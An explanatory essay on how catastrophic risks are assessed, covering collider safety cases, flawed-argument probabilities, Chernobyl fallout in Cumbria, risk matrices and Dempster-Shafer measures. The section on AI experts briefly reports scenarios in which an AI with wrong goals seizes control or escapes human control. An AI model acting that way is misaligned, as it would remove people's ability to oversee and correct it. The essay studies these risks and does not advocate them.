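In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to start a machine that would smash gold nuclei together. Some people feared that it might create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would convert ordinary matter into more of itself until it had consumed the Earth. Physicists had strong theoretical reasons to think this impossible. Two groups also looked for evidence in nature, where cosmic rays cause similar collisions. One group pointed to the Moon's survival through 4.5 billion years of such collisions, and the other to how rarely stars explode.

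In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the Cambridge physicist Kent (2003) objected to how the groups had interpreted their limits on the risk, but didn't challenge the theoretical case. Under the first group's most cautious assumptions, the Moon's survival showed only that ten years of experiments had less than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying the Earth. The group wrote that this left "a comfortable margin of error".

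Kent later suggested how they might have gone wrong. If the collider were almost certain to cause a disaster, cosmic rays should have produced around 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, and the Moon's chance of surviving would have been e^(−10,000), or practically zero. But if the collider had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster, the expected number would be one, and the Moon would have survived with probability e^(−1), or 37%. The Moon's survival therefore rules out a near-certain disaster but is only weak evidence against a 1 in 10,000 risk.

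The second group's main upper limit on the chance of disaster was 1 in 50 million for ten years of experiments. They concluded that the collider could run safely for 500 million years, but if the risk equalled their limit, the chance of disaster over that period would be 63%. Kent also multiplied the limit by the world's population, then 6 billion, and got 120 expected deaths. He thought no government would approve an experiment that was certain to kill 120 people.

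The leader of the second group called this multiplication "absurd". He was right that an upper limit isn't an estimate and that the true risk could be zero. Kent replied that anyone who relies on the limit alone must be willing to accept a risk that high. After he complained, the first group withdrew its reassuring description, tightened its limits by a factor of ten and declined to say what level of risk was acceptable. It now relied on the theoretical arguments. As far as Kent knew, the laboratory never sought approval again using the revised case.

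To find a better standard, Kent looked at British rules for radioactive waste, under which regulators would tolerate at most a risk of roughly one in a million per year of killing about five people. Applying the same limit on expected deaths to an event that would kill everyone alive means that the risk of destroying the Earth must be below about 1 in 10¹⁵ per year. Counting future generations would make the limit stricter. Others preferred an "asteroid test", by which a new risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk of extinction from an asteroid, about 1 in a billion per year. Kent replied that an unavoidable danger doesn't justify adding an avoidable one. He wanted society to agree on limits before anyone proposed an experiment, and he wanted experts with no stake in the experiment to join the debate.

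### Assessors from the same community

Such experts may be hard to find. Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, examined the safety case for the Large Hadron Collider, which the European laboratory CERN built near Geneva and started in 2008. Critics feared the collider might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. All five members of the safety group came from CERN's own theory division. CERN says half the world's particle physicists come there for their research, and many of the others know them.

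Johnson, a law professor, also traced how the safety argument changed. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2001 two teams showed that the new machine might make one if space has extra dimensions. In 2003 a CERN group answered that any black holes would quickly evaporate. The next year a pioneer of the theory of evaporation questioned it. CERN then commissioned a new argument, based partly on the survival of certain dense stars that cosmic rays would have destroyed if these black holes were dangerous.

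This history could show physicists looking for any argument that would support a decision they had already made, but good scientists should also replace an argument when someone finds a weakness in it. John Ellis, a CERN theorist who worked on a safety report, told a magazine that the reviews were "a foregone conclusion". He also said that the evidence from cosmic rays answered each new worry, so he may have meant only that he already found the case overwhelming. The history is stronger evidence that confident experts can be wrong about an argument than that these experts were wrong about the danger.

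Johnson's evidence about how physicists talked is harder to dismiss. CERN's chief scientist told a reporter that officials had instructions to describe the probability as zero rather than very small. In a recorded talk to colleagues, Ellis agreed that he had deliberately avoided the word "probability". He also described persuading Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, to say he had never made an estimate, after Rees had mentioned a limit of 1 in 50 million. The physicists feared that the public would mistake an upper limit for a forecast, which does happen. But this rule also prevented anyone from asking whether the limit was low enough.

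### The chance that the argument is wrong

Even an honest and disinterested expert can make a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. The full probability is then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

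Suppose a report calculates a one in a billion chance of catastrophe. A reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and that if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is also 1 in 1,000. The result is

0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001, or one in a million

This is 1,000 times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. The same two inputs would also raise Fouchier's estimate from about 3 in 100 billion per year to one in a million, more than 30,000 times higher.

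A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw in a safety argument is not pessimistic. One analysis estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all journals received the same scrutiny as the leading ones. In a sample from two leading journals, about 11% of statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding or copying. Johnson notes that a magnet unit for the Large Hadron Collider exploded during a test in 2007 because its designers and four engineering reviews had missed a simple imbalance of forces. None of these figures measures how often safety arguments about catastrophes fail, and many flaws would not change an argument's conclusion.

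Ord and colleagues suggest examining three possible failures separately. The theory may be inadequate, the model may apply it badly, or someone may have made a mistake in the calculation. If T, M and C mean that each of these is sound, and calculation errors are independent of the other two, then

P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C)

This helps a reviewer look for mistakes, but it doesn't help estimate the hardest input, the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. Nobody can measure that chance, and Ord and colleagues accept that accurate values are unlikely. The table varies only this input, keeping the calculated risk at one in a billion and the chance of a flaw at one in 1,000.

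| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Overall chance |
| --- | --- |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |

The last input is therefore a guess, and it can change the answer by a factor of 100,000. The formula also gives 1 in a million for any imagined disaster, however silly, if the reader always puts 1 in 1,000 for both inputs. To avoid this, the reader has to judge how plausible the disaster was before anyone argued against it. For strangelets, physicists would give a very low figure and a worried outsider might give a higher one, so the community still influences the number that is supposed to correct for its mistakes.

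Another objection is that uncertainty can lower an estimate as well as raise it. Ord and colleagues agree in general, but almost any alternative to one in a billion is higher. For an estimate of 10%, a small chance of error would hardly matter, and a large chance could move the figure either way. The formula is much more useful as a warning against taking a tiny number literally than as a way to produce a better one.

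A second argument can help if it is independent of the first. Two independent arguments that each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw would both be flawed only one time in a million, which would reduce the overall risk in the example to about 1 in 500 million. If 5% of flaws affected both arguments, the risk would be about 1 in 20 million. Kent had warned about shared flaws in the collider case, because the evidence from the Moon depends on some of the same physics as the theoretical arguments. Such flaws may also make it impossible to demonstrate that the risk is below his limit of 1 in 10¹⁵, however safe the experiment is.

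### Models of harm from AI

When Beard and colleagues did their review, every source on the danger from AI relied at least partly on opinion. Some researchers had drawn fault trees for an AI catastrophe, but they had no failure records to put in them. In December 2025 SaferAI, a French non-profit organisation, published a method that still uses opinion but breaks the question into smaller ones:

1. The analysts describe a scenario, such as criminals using AI to break into companies' computers.
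2. They divide it into quantities they can estimate, including the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance of success and the damage.
3. They estimate these quantities without help from AI.
4. They choose indicators of what an AI system can do, such as its score on a test of hacking skills.
5. Experts estimate how much a system with that score would change each quantity. The change is called uplift.
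6. A computer combines the estimates, drawing repeatedly from each range to produce a range of possible losses.

With invented numbers, suppose 100 groups each make 10 attempts a year, 5% of the attempts succeed and each success costs $1 million. The yearly loss is

100 × 10 × 0.05 × $1 million = $50 million

If experts think an AI system with a certain test score would raise the number of attempts to 15 and the success rate to 8%, the loss becomes $120 million. A critic who doubts the result can ask which of the two changes is wrong, but couldn't do so with a single figure for "risk from AI". The method also partly addresses Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint about missing reference classes, because analysts can estimate the first total from records of past cybercrime.

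The fifth step is the weakest. A hacking test measures how well a system solves set problems, while a real attacker also has to choose victims, avoid the police and collect the money. When SaferAI applied the method to cyberattacks, it got most of its uplift estimates from language models instructed to answer as specialists would. These simulated experts cost little to run, so analysts can repeat the exercise whenever a new AI system appears. But those based on the same model have learned from the same text, so their agreement may be little more informative than a single opinion. A human panel could use the IDEA protocol to exchange reasons before giving final estimates, although this would take much longer.

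Cybercrime is also an unusually favourable case, because uplift multiplies a risk that already exists. There is no existing rate at which AI systems escape human control, so analysts who model that scenario have to estimate at least one of its main probabilities outright, much as Fouchier did with his factor of ten.

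## Interpretive and qualitative studies of risk: what they find and where they fail

A risk calculation can be wrong because of something the experts never thought to ask about, such as how people live near a hazard. Researchers who interview those people sometimes find the missing fact and can also learn why people don't believe the experts. Brian Wynne's study of Cumbrian sheep farmers after the Chernobyl accident is the best-known example.

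### A three-week ban that lasted 26 years

In early May 1986, thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium from Chernobyl onto the hills of Cumbria, Wales and Scotland. Government scientists said the fallout would have no effect. On 13 May officials found 1,500 becquerels (radioactive decays per second) of caesium per kilogram in Cumbrian lamb, 50% above the official limit. On 20 June the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the affected parts of Cumbria and North Wales, and said the ban would last three weeks.

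The prediction had a sensible basis. Nisbet (2026), in *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK*, explains that lambs excrete caesium quickly, so the level in their meat halves about every 12 days. If a lamb stops taking in caesium, the level C after t days is

C(t) = C(0) × (1/2)^(t/12)

A lamb at 1,500 becquerels would fall to the limit of 1,000 in a week, and even one at 3,300 would be below it in three weeks.

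But the lambs were still taking in caesium. The scientists were relying on research into lowland clay soils, which bind caesium so that plants can't absorb it. Hill soils are acid and peaty, so the caesium passed from the soil into new grass and back into the lambs. In late July the government extended the ban indefinitely. More than 4 million sheep on about 9,000 British farms came under restrictions. Parliamentary records show that 150 Cumbrian holdings were still restricted in November 1989 (Hansard, 1989), and the government lifted the last restrictions in June 2012.

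The farmers did not know about the soil chemistry either. Some ecologists later told the interviewers that they had known and had warned the government, but that its advisers thought like physicists and ignored them. The farmers did, however, know how hill farming works. *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (Wynne, 1992) describes officials advising them to keep their lambs on the cleaner valley pastures until the caesium fell. Hill farms have very little valley grass, and one farmer said that it would "be reduced to a desert in days". Keeping this year's lambs would also harm next year's. Farmers who waited as advised could lose their compensation because they had not sold within the set period. Another official expected caesium levels to drop once the sheep were eating bought-in feed such as straw, but a farmer said that no sheep would even look at it.

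All of this affects whether anyone could follow the advice and how much the accident cost, but not the 12-day halving time. An analyst who assumed that farmers could simply wait would have underestimated the harm even with a correct soil model.

### How the farmers judged the experts

Many farmers suspected that the caesium came from Sellafield, the nuclear complex on the Cumbrian coast, not Chernobyl. The area of lasting contamination formed a crescent close to the site. A reactor fire there in 1957, when the site was called Windscale, had spread caesium over much the same hills.

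Scientists had a good argument against this. Caesium-134 decays much faster than caesium-137, so the ratio of 137 to 134 rises as the material ages. It was about two to one in fresh fallout from Chernobyl and would have been about ten to one in typical material from Sellafield. (Wynne gives caesium-134 a half-life of less than a year. It is about two years, but the argument still works.)

When the interviewers asked farmers why they doubted this evidence, many started talking about the 1957 fire. The interviewers at first thought the farmers had not answered the question, but then realised that they were explaining their doubt. The authorities had been secretive about the fire, so the farmers saw no reason to believe them now. A tick-box questionnaire would probably have missed this connection.

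The farmers had other reasons to distrust the experts. The same experts had been just as confident that there would be no effects, and then that the ban would be short. Farmers also watched the measurements being made on their own land. One described a day when 13 or 14 sheep failed the radiation test, and the inspector retested them and got the number down to three. From such remarks, Wynne inferred that the farmers judged experts by whether their predictions came true, whether they took account of what other people knew, whether they admitted mistakes, and whom they worked for.

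Officials later conceded that only about half the caesium came from Chernobyl. The rest came from sources including nuclear weapons tests and the 1957 fire. The farmers were right that some of the contamination was old, although this doesn't mean Sellafield was the main source. They can reasonably use their standards to decide whom to trust, but not to determine where the caesium came from.

Most farmers kept these suspicions private. Many had relatives or neighbours who worked at Sellafield, and they refused to criticise it in media interviews. Wynne thought that an ordinary attitude survey might have recorded them as "don't knows".

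### How well the interpretation was checked

Wynne and his colleagues conducted more than 50 interviews, each one to two hours long, with farmers, farmers' wives, officials, scientists and others. Two colleagues did most of them, and Wynne joined about 12. They returned to some people, so they could notice changes of mind, and they attended public meetings and markets. But they transcribed only the parts that seemed relevant, and may have left out remarks that didn't fit their interpretation. The paper doesn't explain how they chose the farmers or how many of them held each view, so a reader can't tell whether "many farmers" means a quarter of them or nearly all.

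One of the study's most quoted stories is less certain than it looks. To see if the mineral bentonite would bind the caesium, scientists spread it on hill plots and fenced sheep in there. The farmers warned that sheep used to roaming the open hills would lose weight behind fences and ruin the experiment. According to Wynne, the scientists ignored them and later abandoned the trials for that reason. But he mentions in a note that the scientists suggested in their paper that the bentonite might have caused the weight loss. The trial included sheep on plots without bentonite. If those sheep lost as much weight as the others, the farmers' explanation is the better one, but Wynne doesn't report their weights.

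Wynne's main conclusion, that the farmers distrusted the experts because they felt their identity as skilled specialists was under threat, is harder to test. Times Higher Education's *Woolly thinking in the field* questioned this reading. A simpler explanation is that the experts had repeatedly been wrong, at the farmers' expense, and had not admitted it. Wynne noticed that the farmers accused scientists both of knowing all along that the contamination would last and of being too arrogant to see their own ignorance. These accusations contradict each other, but he thought they made sense as a defence of identity. If contradictory beliefs support his theory as well as consistent ones would, it is hard to see what a farmer could have said that would count against it.

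Comparisons would better test explanations of the farmers' distrust. Farmers trusted scientists from a local ecology institute more than those from the ministry because the local scientists listened and admitted uncertainty. This supports the view that experts' conduct matters as well as their results. Welsh farmers had suffered from the same failed prediction but did not live beside Sellafield, so similar interviews in Wales could have shown how much of the distrust came from the site's history. Nisbet, a radiation protection specialist, agrees with much of Wynne's account, but she relies on his work for the farmers' early views, so her agreement does not independently confirm it.

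Interviews also could not show whether the lamb was safe to eat. In 2010 and 2011 the Food Standards Agency had sheep monitored as they came off the hills, when their caesium levels were highest, and estimated the radiation dose to people who ate a lot of this lamb. Nisbet reports that the estimated dose was at most 0.21 millisieverts a year, against a reference level of 1. Using the standard conversion factor for caesium-137, an adult would have to eat about 77 kilograms a year of lamb with caesium at the old limit to receive 1 millisievert.

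For two decades before that, farmers, officials and the meat trade had discussed alternatives to the restrictions and mostly preferred to keep testing every sheep before sale. They had good reasons, including the reputation of their lamb. But the talks left the old limit in place, and only a new calculation showed that the lamb was safe without it.

### Mapping an argument about a crop

Wynne mainly studied one side of a dispute. Andy Stirling and Sue Mayer wanted to compare several sides, and in *Rethinking risk* (1999) they tried a method they called multi-criteria mapping on the British argument over a genetically modified (GM) oilseed rape. Mayer worked for GeneWatch, a group that monitors genetic technologies. The food company Unilever paid for the study, and environmental and consumer organisations advised on it, so no single interest controlled the work.

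Stirling and Mayer (2001), in *A Novel Approach to the Appraisal of Technological Risk*, complained that official assessments left out many possible effects of GM crops. In mapping, the participants decide what to include:

1. Each participant considers a set of options and can add others. For a GM crop, these might include organic farming or growing the crop under stricter controls.
2. The participant chooses the criteria for judging them, such as farm income or effects on wildlife.
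3. The participant scores every option on each criterion twice, under pessimistic and optimistic assumptions, and explains the assumptions.
4. The participant gives each criterion a weight, and the analyst combines weights and scores into a range for each option.

In an invented example, two people agree on all the scores, out of 100. They give a GM crop 70 to 90 for farm income and 20 to 60 for wildlife, and organic farming 40 to 50 for income and 70 to 80 for wildlife.

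| Weights | GM crop | Organic farming |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Income 70%, wildlife 30% | 55 to 81 | 49 to 59 |
| Income 30%, wildlife 70% | 35 to 69 | 61 to 71 |

The first person prefers the GM crop and the second prefers organic farming, although they agree about every effect. The ranges also overlap, so the first person would prefer organic farming if it did well and the GM crop did badly. A third person might add a criterion, such as dependence on one seed company, and rank the options differently. A regulator who asks only whether the GM crop is safe would notice none of this, because that question doesn't compare the crop with any alternative.

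The method records reasons as well as scores. *Unpacking sustainabilities in diverse transition contexts*, a later study of solar power and urban transport in India and Thailand, describes it as a hybrid that gives equal attention to quantitative and qualitative methods. It also includes a check on interpretation. According to *Evaluating Animal-Based Foods and Plant-Based Alternatives Using Multi-Criteria and SWOT Analyses*, participants see the results immediately and can change their answers. If the ranking surprises them, either they have learned something about their own views or the criteria leave out something they care about.

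Whoever chooses the criteria can change the ranking, but a field trial could still show that both people in the example are wrong about wildlife. Mayer and Stirling (2004) therefore overstate the case in the subtitle of *GM crops*, "Those who choose the questions determine the answers". Mapping is good evidence that communities choose which harms to count. It would be evidence of social shaping only if people with the same information scored the same effect differently, and even then the analyst would have to rule out other differences in what they knew. The method would lose much of its point if the same people produced quite different maps a month later, or if changing the weights and criteria hardly affected the rankings.

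### Several catastrophes behind one percentage

For *Big Picture AI Safety*, Euan McLean interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. He asked whether AI could cause an existential catastrophe and how one would most likely happen. Most of the experts took this term to mean the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which doesn't require everyone to die.

Seven of them accepted, to some degree, the story in which an AI system with the wrong goals seizes control of the world, and two rejected it. One of the two, Alex Turner, pointed out that language models usually understand what people want, and thought that an AI would take over only if a person told it to. Others had different fears. Gillian Hadfield worried that banks, courts and other institutions would come to depend on AI systems that don't follow society's rules, and that people would lose trust in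 these institutions, as in a bank run. Daniel Filan imagined AI systems running the economy by themselves while humans lived in something like a wildlife reserve.

A single percentage can hide disagreement about which risks matter and what to do about them. Nora Belrose, for example, gave about a 1% chance to an AI takeover and about 5% to extreme inequality that becomes permanent. In a survey that asked for one number, she might have answered 6%. Someone who feared only that terrorists would misuse freely available AI models could give the same answer, and an official who saw only the two numbers would think they agreed. But Belrose wanted companies to release their models openly, so that a small elite would not control them, while the other person would probably want to stop such releases.

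Many interviewees complained that asking for a probability was unhelpful, and said the important thing was that it wasn't zero. That is a poor standard, since hardly any imaginable disaster has a probability of exactly zero.

McLean warned readers to take his findings lightly. He chose interviewees for their seniority and their range of opinions and backgrounds, but also because they were easy to find. All of them already took the danger at least somewhat seriously. Several criticised the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an influential early AI safety group, but none of the members he approached was available for an interview. The questions changed over the year, and not every topic came up in every interview, so we can't infer from the count of seven to two what the other eight thought.

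McLean also influenced the answers. Many people were so uncertain that he had to push them to describe any plausible catastrophe, so some may have offered a story just to be helpful. For a chart of how many major breakthroughs people expected before human-level AI, he asked some of them directly and inferred the rest from what he jokingly called the "vibe of the conversation". Many participants commented on drafts, which should have caught misquotations. A second researcher could provide a stricter check by sorting the same transcripts without seeing McLean's categories. If that researcher found that nearly everyone's main fear was a takeover, McLean's picture of a divided field would be in doubt.

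*Global policymakers and catastrophic risk* (Nathan and Hyams, 2021) reports 16 interviews with civil servants and others who worked on AI or biotechnology policy. Most interviewees doubted that existing arrangements could cope with a catastrophe, and several thought governments would improve them only after a disaster. In early 2020, a United Nations official responsible for health security said that if a crisis came the next day, it would be too late. An interviewee who had written AI policy did not know how governments would respond to a large international crisis involving AI. Risk models usually need some assumption about how well governments will respond, and these interviews are a reason not to assume that governments will respond well.

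Nathan and Hyams grouped labelled passages into themes, adjusting the labels as they went. They placed both "optimism" and "reactiveness" under the theme of scepticism. Another researcher might have made optimism a theme of its own, and the paper would then have given a more mixed impression of the same interviews. In their method, the researcher's judgement is part of the analysis, so two people don't have to arrive at the same themes.

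### Who gets asked and who speaks

Researchers often turn to interviews because they distrust official experts, but their choice of interviewees can still favour people with high standing. Nathan and Hyams started with trusted contacts and asked them to suggest others. This gave them access to very senior people who might have refused a stranger, but people tend to recommend colleagues they respect and often agree with. They also treated each interviewee as the expert, which encourages people to talk but makes it awkward to challenge them. McLean chose interviewees partly for their seniority. One of them, Adam Gleave, heads FAR AI, which published the results.

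Social standing also affects what people say when asked. One Cumbrian farmer compared arguing with scientists to arguing with a doctor, and another said "you can think your own ideas". The interviewers heard this because they met people privately and more than once. At a public meeting, the same farmers might have said nothing, and an observer could have taken their silence for agreement.

Reputation could distort an average in a similar way, but anyone can recalculate the average without the famous expert. Readers can't redo an interpretation without that expert, because they rarely have the transcripts and depend on the passages the researcher chose to quote.

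### Scores in words

Interview findings also can't be added together or compared on a common scale. Nobody can combine the farmers' distrust with Hadfield's fear of failing institutions, or work out which deserves more public money. Officials with limited budgets have to compare hazards, so many of them ask people to rate each one as low, medium or high. Although these ratings use words, they are measurements on a coarse scale, and they leave out the reasons that make an interview worth doing.

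One project used both methods and shows how they differ. In *Societal Risk Evaluation Scheme (SRES)*, Cummings and Kuzma (2017) wanted to anticipate problems with uses of synthetic biology, including engineered microbes for mining and an attempt to bring back the extinct passenger pigeon. They interviewed 48 specialists, then used the interviews to design an online survey, which 35 people completed. The survey covered eight components of risk, among them health hazards, public concern and whether the damage was reversible.

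The survey measured only the worries the researchers had listed, so it could miss others that interviews might reveal, but it made the four technologies easier to compare. The panel was not a neutral sample, since 17 of its 35 members worked at universities and only five at campaign groups or other non-profits. Cummings and Kuzma advised caution in using the scores for current decisions.

The most common tool of this kind is the risk matrix, a grid with probability on one side and damage on the other. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the American risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox proved that such a grid can rank hazards worse than chance. A small matrix is enough to show how. Suppose that a company calls a yearly probability high if it is at least 50%, and damage high if it is at least $50 million. A hazard that is high on both counts gets the rating "high", a hazard that is high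 on one gets "medium", and a hazard that is high on neither gets "low". The company faces two hazards:

| Hazard | Yearly probability | Damage | Expected yearly loss | Rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flood | 40% | $35 million | $14 million | Low |
| Fire | 65% | $10 million | $6.5 million | Medium |

The company would deal with the fire first, although the flood's expected loss is more than twice as large. In both rows, the probability in per cent and the damage in millions of dollars add up to 75. For any such hazard, a "low" rating means an expected loss of more than $12.5 million and a "medium" rating means $12.5 million or less. So whenever the matrix gives two of these hazards different ratings, it puts them in the wrong order, which is worse than ordering them at random.

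The result depends on probability falling as damage rises, which is common because small accidents usually happen more often than large ones. If probability and damage rose together, the matrix would do much better. Kaplan and Garrick would also object to ranking hazards by expected loss, but their objection applies to the matrix too, because it reduces each hazard to a single rating. Smaller cells reduce the errors without removing them, and people may still disagree about what "high" means, whatever the size of the cells.

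For catastrophes, the main problem with the matrix is that its bottom row groups very different probabilities together. Suppose that row covers every yearly probability below 1 in 1,000. Ron Fouchier estimated that his altered flu viruses would cause an outbreak less than once in 33 billion years, while the low end of his critics' range for such work was 1 in 10,000 per laboratory per year. Both figures would go in the same cell, so an official who saw only the matrix would not know that the estimates disagreed.

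## Ways to state uncertainty without a single probability

A single probability doesn't show how much the person giving it knows. The bettor in the earlier example gave 50% to heads for both a well-tested coin and an unexamined one. Analysts have developed several formats that keep some numbers and add information about the evidence behind them. Experts still have to use judgement to supply that information, and a format may make that judgement visible to readers or only move it to another step of the assessment.

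### Belief and Plausibility

P(doom) is an informal name for a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, advises officials to ask for more than this one number. He recommends two measures from a theory of evidence that Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s. Belief is the strength of the evidence for a claim, on a scale from 0 to 1. Plausibility is 1 minus the strength of the evidence against the claim.

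Lohn's example is a six-sided die of which someone has seen only three sides. One has a star and two are blank. Before the next roll, that person can give three different answers about a star:

- At least one side has a star, so Belief is 1/6, or 17%.
- Two sides certainly have no star, but the other four might, so Plausibility is 4/6, or 67%.
- One in three of the sides they have seen has a star. If the unseen sides are similar, the probability is 1/3, or 33%.

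The gap between 17% and 67% comes entirely from the unseen sides, and turning the die over would close it.

Lohn writes such a state of knowledge as [C, N, I], where C is certainty that the event will happen, N is certainty that it won't, and I is ignorance. They add up to one, so the die is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief is C, Plausibility is 1 − N, and he converts the triplet to a probability with

p = C / (C + N)

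Very different triplets can give the same probability. Lohn shows this with 25%, the concerned group's first estimate in the 2023 study of disagreement about AI.

| Triplet | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% |

An expert who gives the first triplet claims to know everything relevant and still puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in four, while an expert who gives the second knows almost nothing either way.

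The conversion formula is weaker than the triplet. Dividing by C + N means assuming that the unknown part would split in the same proportion as the known part. That may be a reasonable guess for a die with half its sides visible, but the second expert's 25% depends on 0.4% of the relevant evidence. Splitting the unknown part evenly instead would make the same expert's probability 49.9%. For an expert with very little evidence for a catastrophe and none against it, [0.001, 0, 0.999], Lohn's formula would give 100%.

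It is therefore better to ask experts for the triplet than to work with the converted number. Lohn suggests that officials keep asking for a probability, but also ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. The answers would reveal a judgement that a single percentage hides. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who has often criticised the theory, agrees that it suits the way people summarise what they have observed.

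But the answers would still be guesses, and Lohn accepts that experts have had less practice giving them than giving probabilities. They are also harder to check against outcomes. If a forecaster gives a set of events a Belief of 10% and a Plausibility of 90%, the forecast is consistent with almost any share of them happening.

### Combining experts who disagree

Suppose that one expert is 15% certain of a catastrophe and another is 20% certain. Before combining their views, an analyst has to decide what the remaining 85% and 80% mean. If both experts are certain that there will otherwise be no catastrophe, their triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. The analyst multiplies them:

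- Both expect a catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03
- Both expect none: 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68
- They conflict: 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.29

Under Dempster's rule, the analyst discards the conflict and scales up the rest, so Belief is 0.03 / 0.71, or about 4%. Under Ronald Yager's rule, the analyst counts the conflict as ignorance. The table shows Lohn's results for these and two other cases.

| What the analyst assumes about the remaining 85% and 80% | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
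| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The experts are ignorant | Either | 32% | 100% |
| The experts are certain of no catastrophe | Dempster | 4% | 4% |
| The experts are certain of no catastrophe | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| As above, but each expert is only 30% reliable | Dempster | 8% | 58% |

Belief ranges from 3% to 32% for the same expert statements, so the analyst here is making a judgement that would otherwise be left to the experts. Readers can see this only if the analyst publishes the alternatives, as Lohn does.

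Both rules also require independent experts. Suppose ten researchers each have a Belief of 10% and are ignorant about the rest. Their combined Belief is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. But if nine of them copied the tenth, the combined Belief should have stayed at 10%. For experts who have read the same evidence, Lohn recommends a different method that works more like an average.

The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh raised the best-known objection to Dempster's rule, which is that it can give odd results when experts strongly disagree. For example, two investigators might disagree about what caused a factory explosion. One assigns 99% to gas and 1% to an electrical fault, while the other assigns 99% to sabotage and 1% to an electrical fault. The electrical fault is the only cause they both consider possible. Dempster's rule multiplies their figures for it (0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001), discards everything else,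 and scales the result up to 100%, so a cause that both investigators thought very unlikely becomes certain.

This result is unreliable because it depends on each investigator having declared the other's favourite cause impossible. A defender can say it is correct given those declarations, but real experts are rarely that sure. If each moves one percentage point from their favourite cause to ignorance, the rule gives 49% each to gas and sabotage, and the electrical fault falls from 100% to 1.5%. Lohn admits that these strange results are an important shortcoming. Applied to the original pair, Yager's rule would assign almost everything to ignorance, which is less misleading but gives the factory's owner little help.

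### Ranges that leave options unranked

An analyst can also replace a single probability with a range, an approach known as imprecise probability. Belief and Plausibility sometimes serve as the ends of such a range, but Lohn warns that they may not do so after an analyst has combined conflicting expert judgments.

A range can show how much of an estimate comes from an assumption. The first two-pump cooling system failed about once in 900 demands if its pumps failed independently. An analyst who knows nothing about shared causes can say only that both pumps fail together between never and once in 100 demands, the failure rate of a single pump. With power failures included, the cooling fails between once in 1,000 and about once in 90 demands. The width of this range reflects what the analyst doesn't know about shared causes, and anyone who wants to narrow it has to give a reason.

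Decisions are harder to make with a range than with a single probability. One cautious approach is to reject an option only if another is better at every probability in the range. The next table applies this to the earlier $10 billion safety rule (the cheap rule), which removes a tenth of the risk of a $100 trillion catastrophe, and to a new strict rule, which costs $1 trillion and removes a fifth. The probabilities are the sceptical and concerned groups' final medians from the 2023 study, and the losses include the cost of each rule.

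| Option | Expected loss at 0.12% | Expected loss at 20% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Do nothing | $120 billion | $20 trillion |
| Cheap rule | $118 billion | $18.01 trillion |
| Strict rule | $1,096 billion | $17 trillion |

As before, the cheap rule beats doing nothing on either estimate, so we can rule out doing nothing. The range doesn't settle whether the cheap rule is better than the strict one, because the cheap rule is better only if the probability is below 9.9%.

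The government then needs some way to choose. It will pick the strict rule if it prepares for the worst case, but the cheap one if it takes the geometric mean of the two probabilities, about 1.5%. Whichever rule it picks, it makes a single trade-off between cost and harm, and so implies a probability above or below 9.9%. Bayesians object to ranges for this reason, and the objection applies equally to Belief and Plausibility.

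A Bayesian can add that people who refuse to settle on one number may miss a certain profit. Suppose someone judges bets on Lohn's die by their worst case. They will pay at most 17 cents for a ticket worth $1 if a star comes up, and at most 33 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. If a seller offers the first for 30 cents and later the second for 40 cents, they will refuse both, although the pair would have cost 70 cents and certainly paid $1. They could avoid this mistake by considering the offers together, but governments often consider policies one at a time.

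These objections show that a range alone doesn't determine what to do. But decision-makers can still use it to see which choices depend on the experts' disagreement, something a single average can't show.

Choosing the ends of the range also takes judgement, and an expert's standing can affect the choice. If the government includes one more sceptic, whose estimate is 0.05%, doing nothing becomes the best option at the low end, and the range no longer rules out any option. Somebody has to decide whether that sceptic is respectable enough to include. Adding the same estimate to an average of many would hardly change the average.

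### Grading the evidence behind a number

Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz, who developed the idea of post-normal science, also proposed a notation called NUSAP for the quality of an estimate. The letters stand for numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree. The pedigree is a set of scores from 0 to 4 for how people produced the number and how their colleagues regard it.

Funtowicz and Ravetz, in *Indicators*, applied the notation to a forecast that the journal *Nature* had criticised in 1987. The World Resources Institute, an environmental research group, had predicted that the Earth would warm by 1.6 to 4.5°C over about 40 years. In NUSAP this becomes

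3 : °C, 2030 : ±50% : Low : (2, 2, 3, 1)

The table explains the four scores in the pedigree.

| What they scored | Score | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Theory | 2 | The forecast came from computer models without an adequate theory behind them |
| Data | 2 | Researchers had calculated most inputs instead of measuring them |
| Acceptance by peers | 3 | *Nature* had criticised the policy conclusions more than the figure |
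| Consensus in the field | 1 | The field was too new even to have competing schools |

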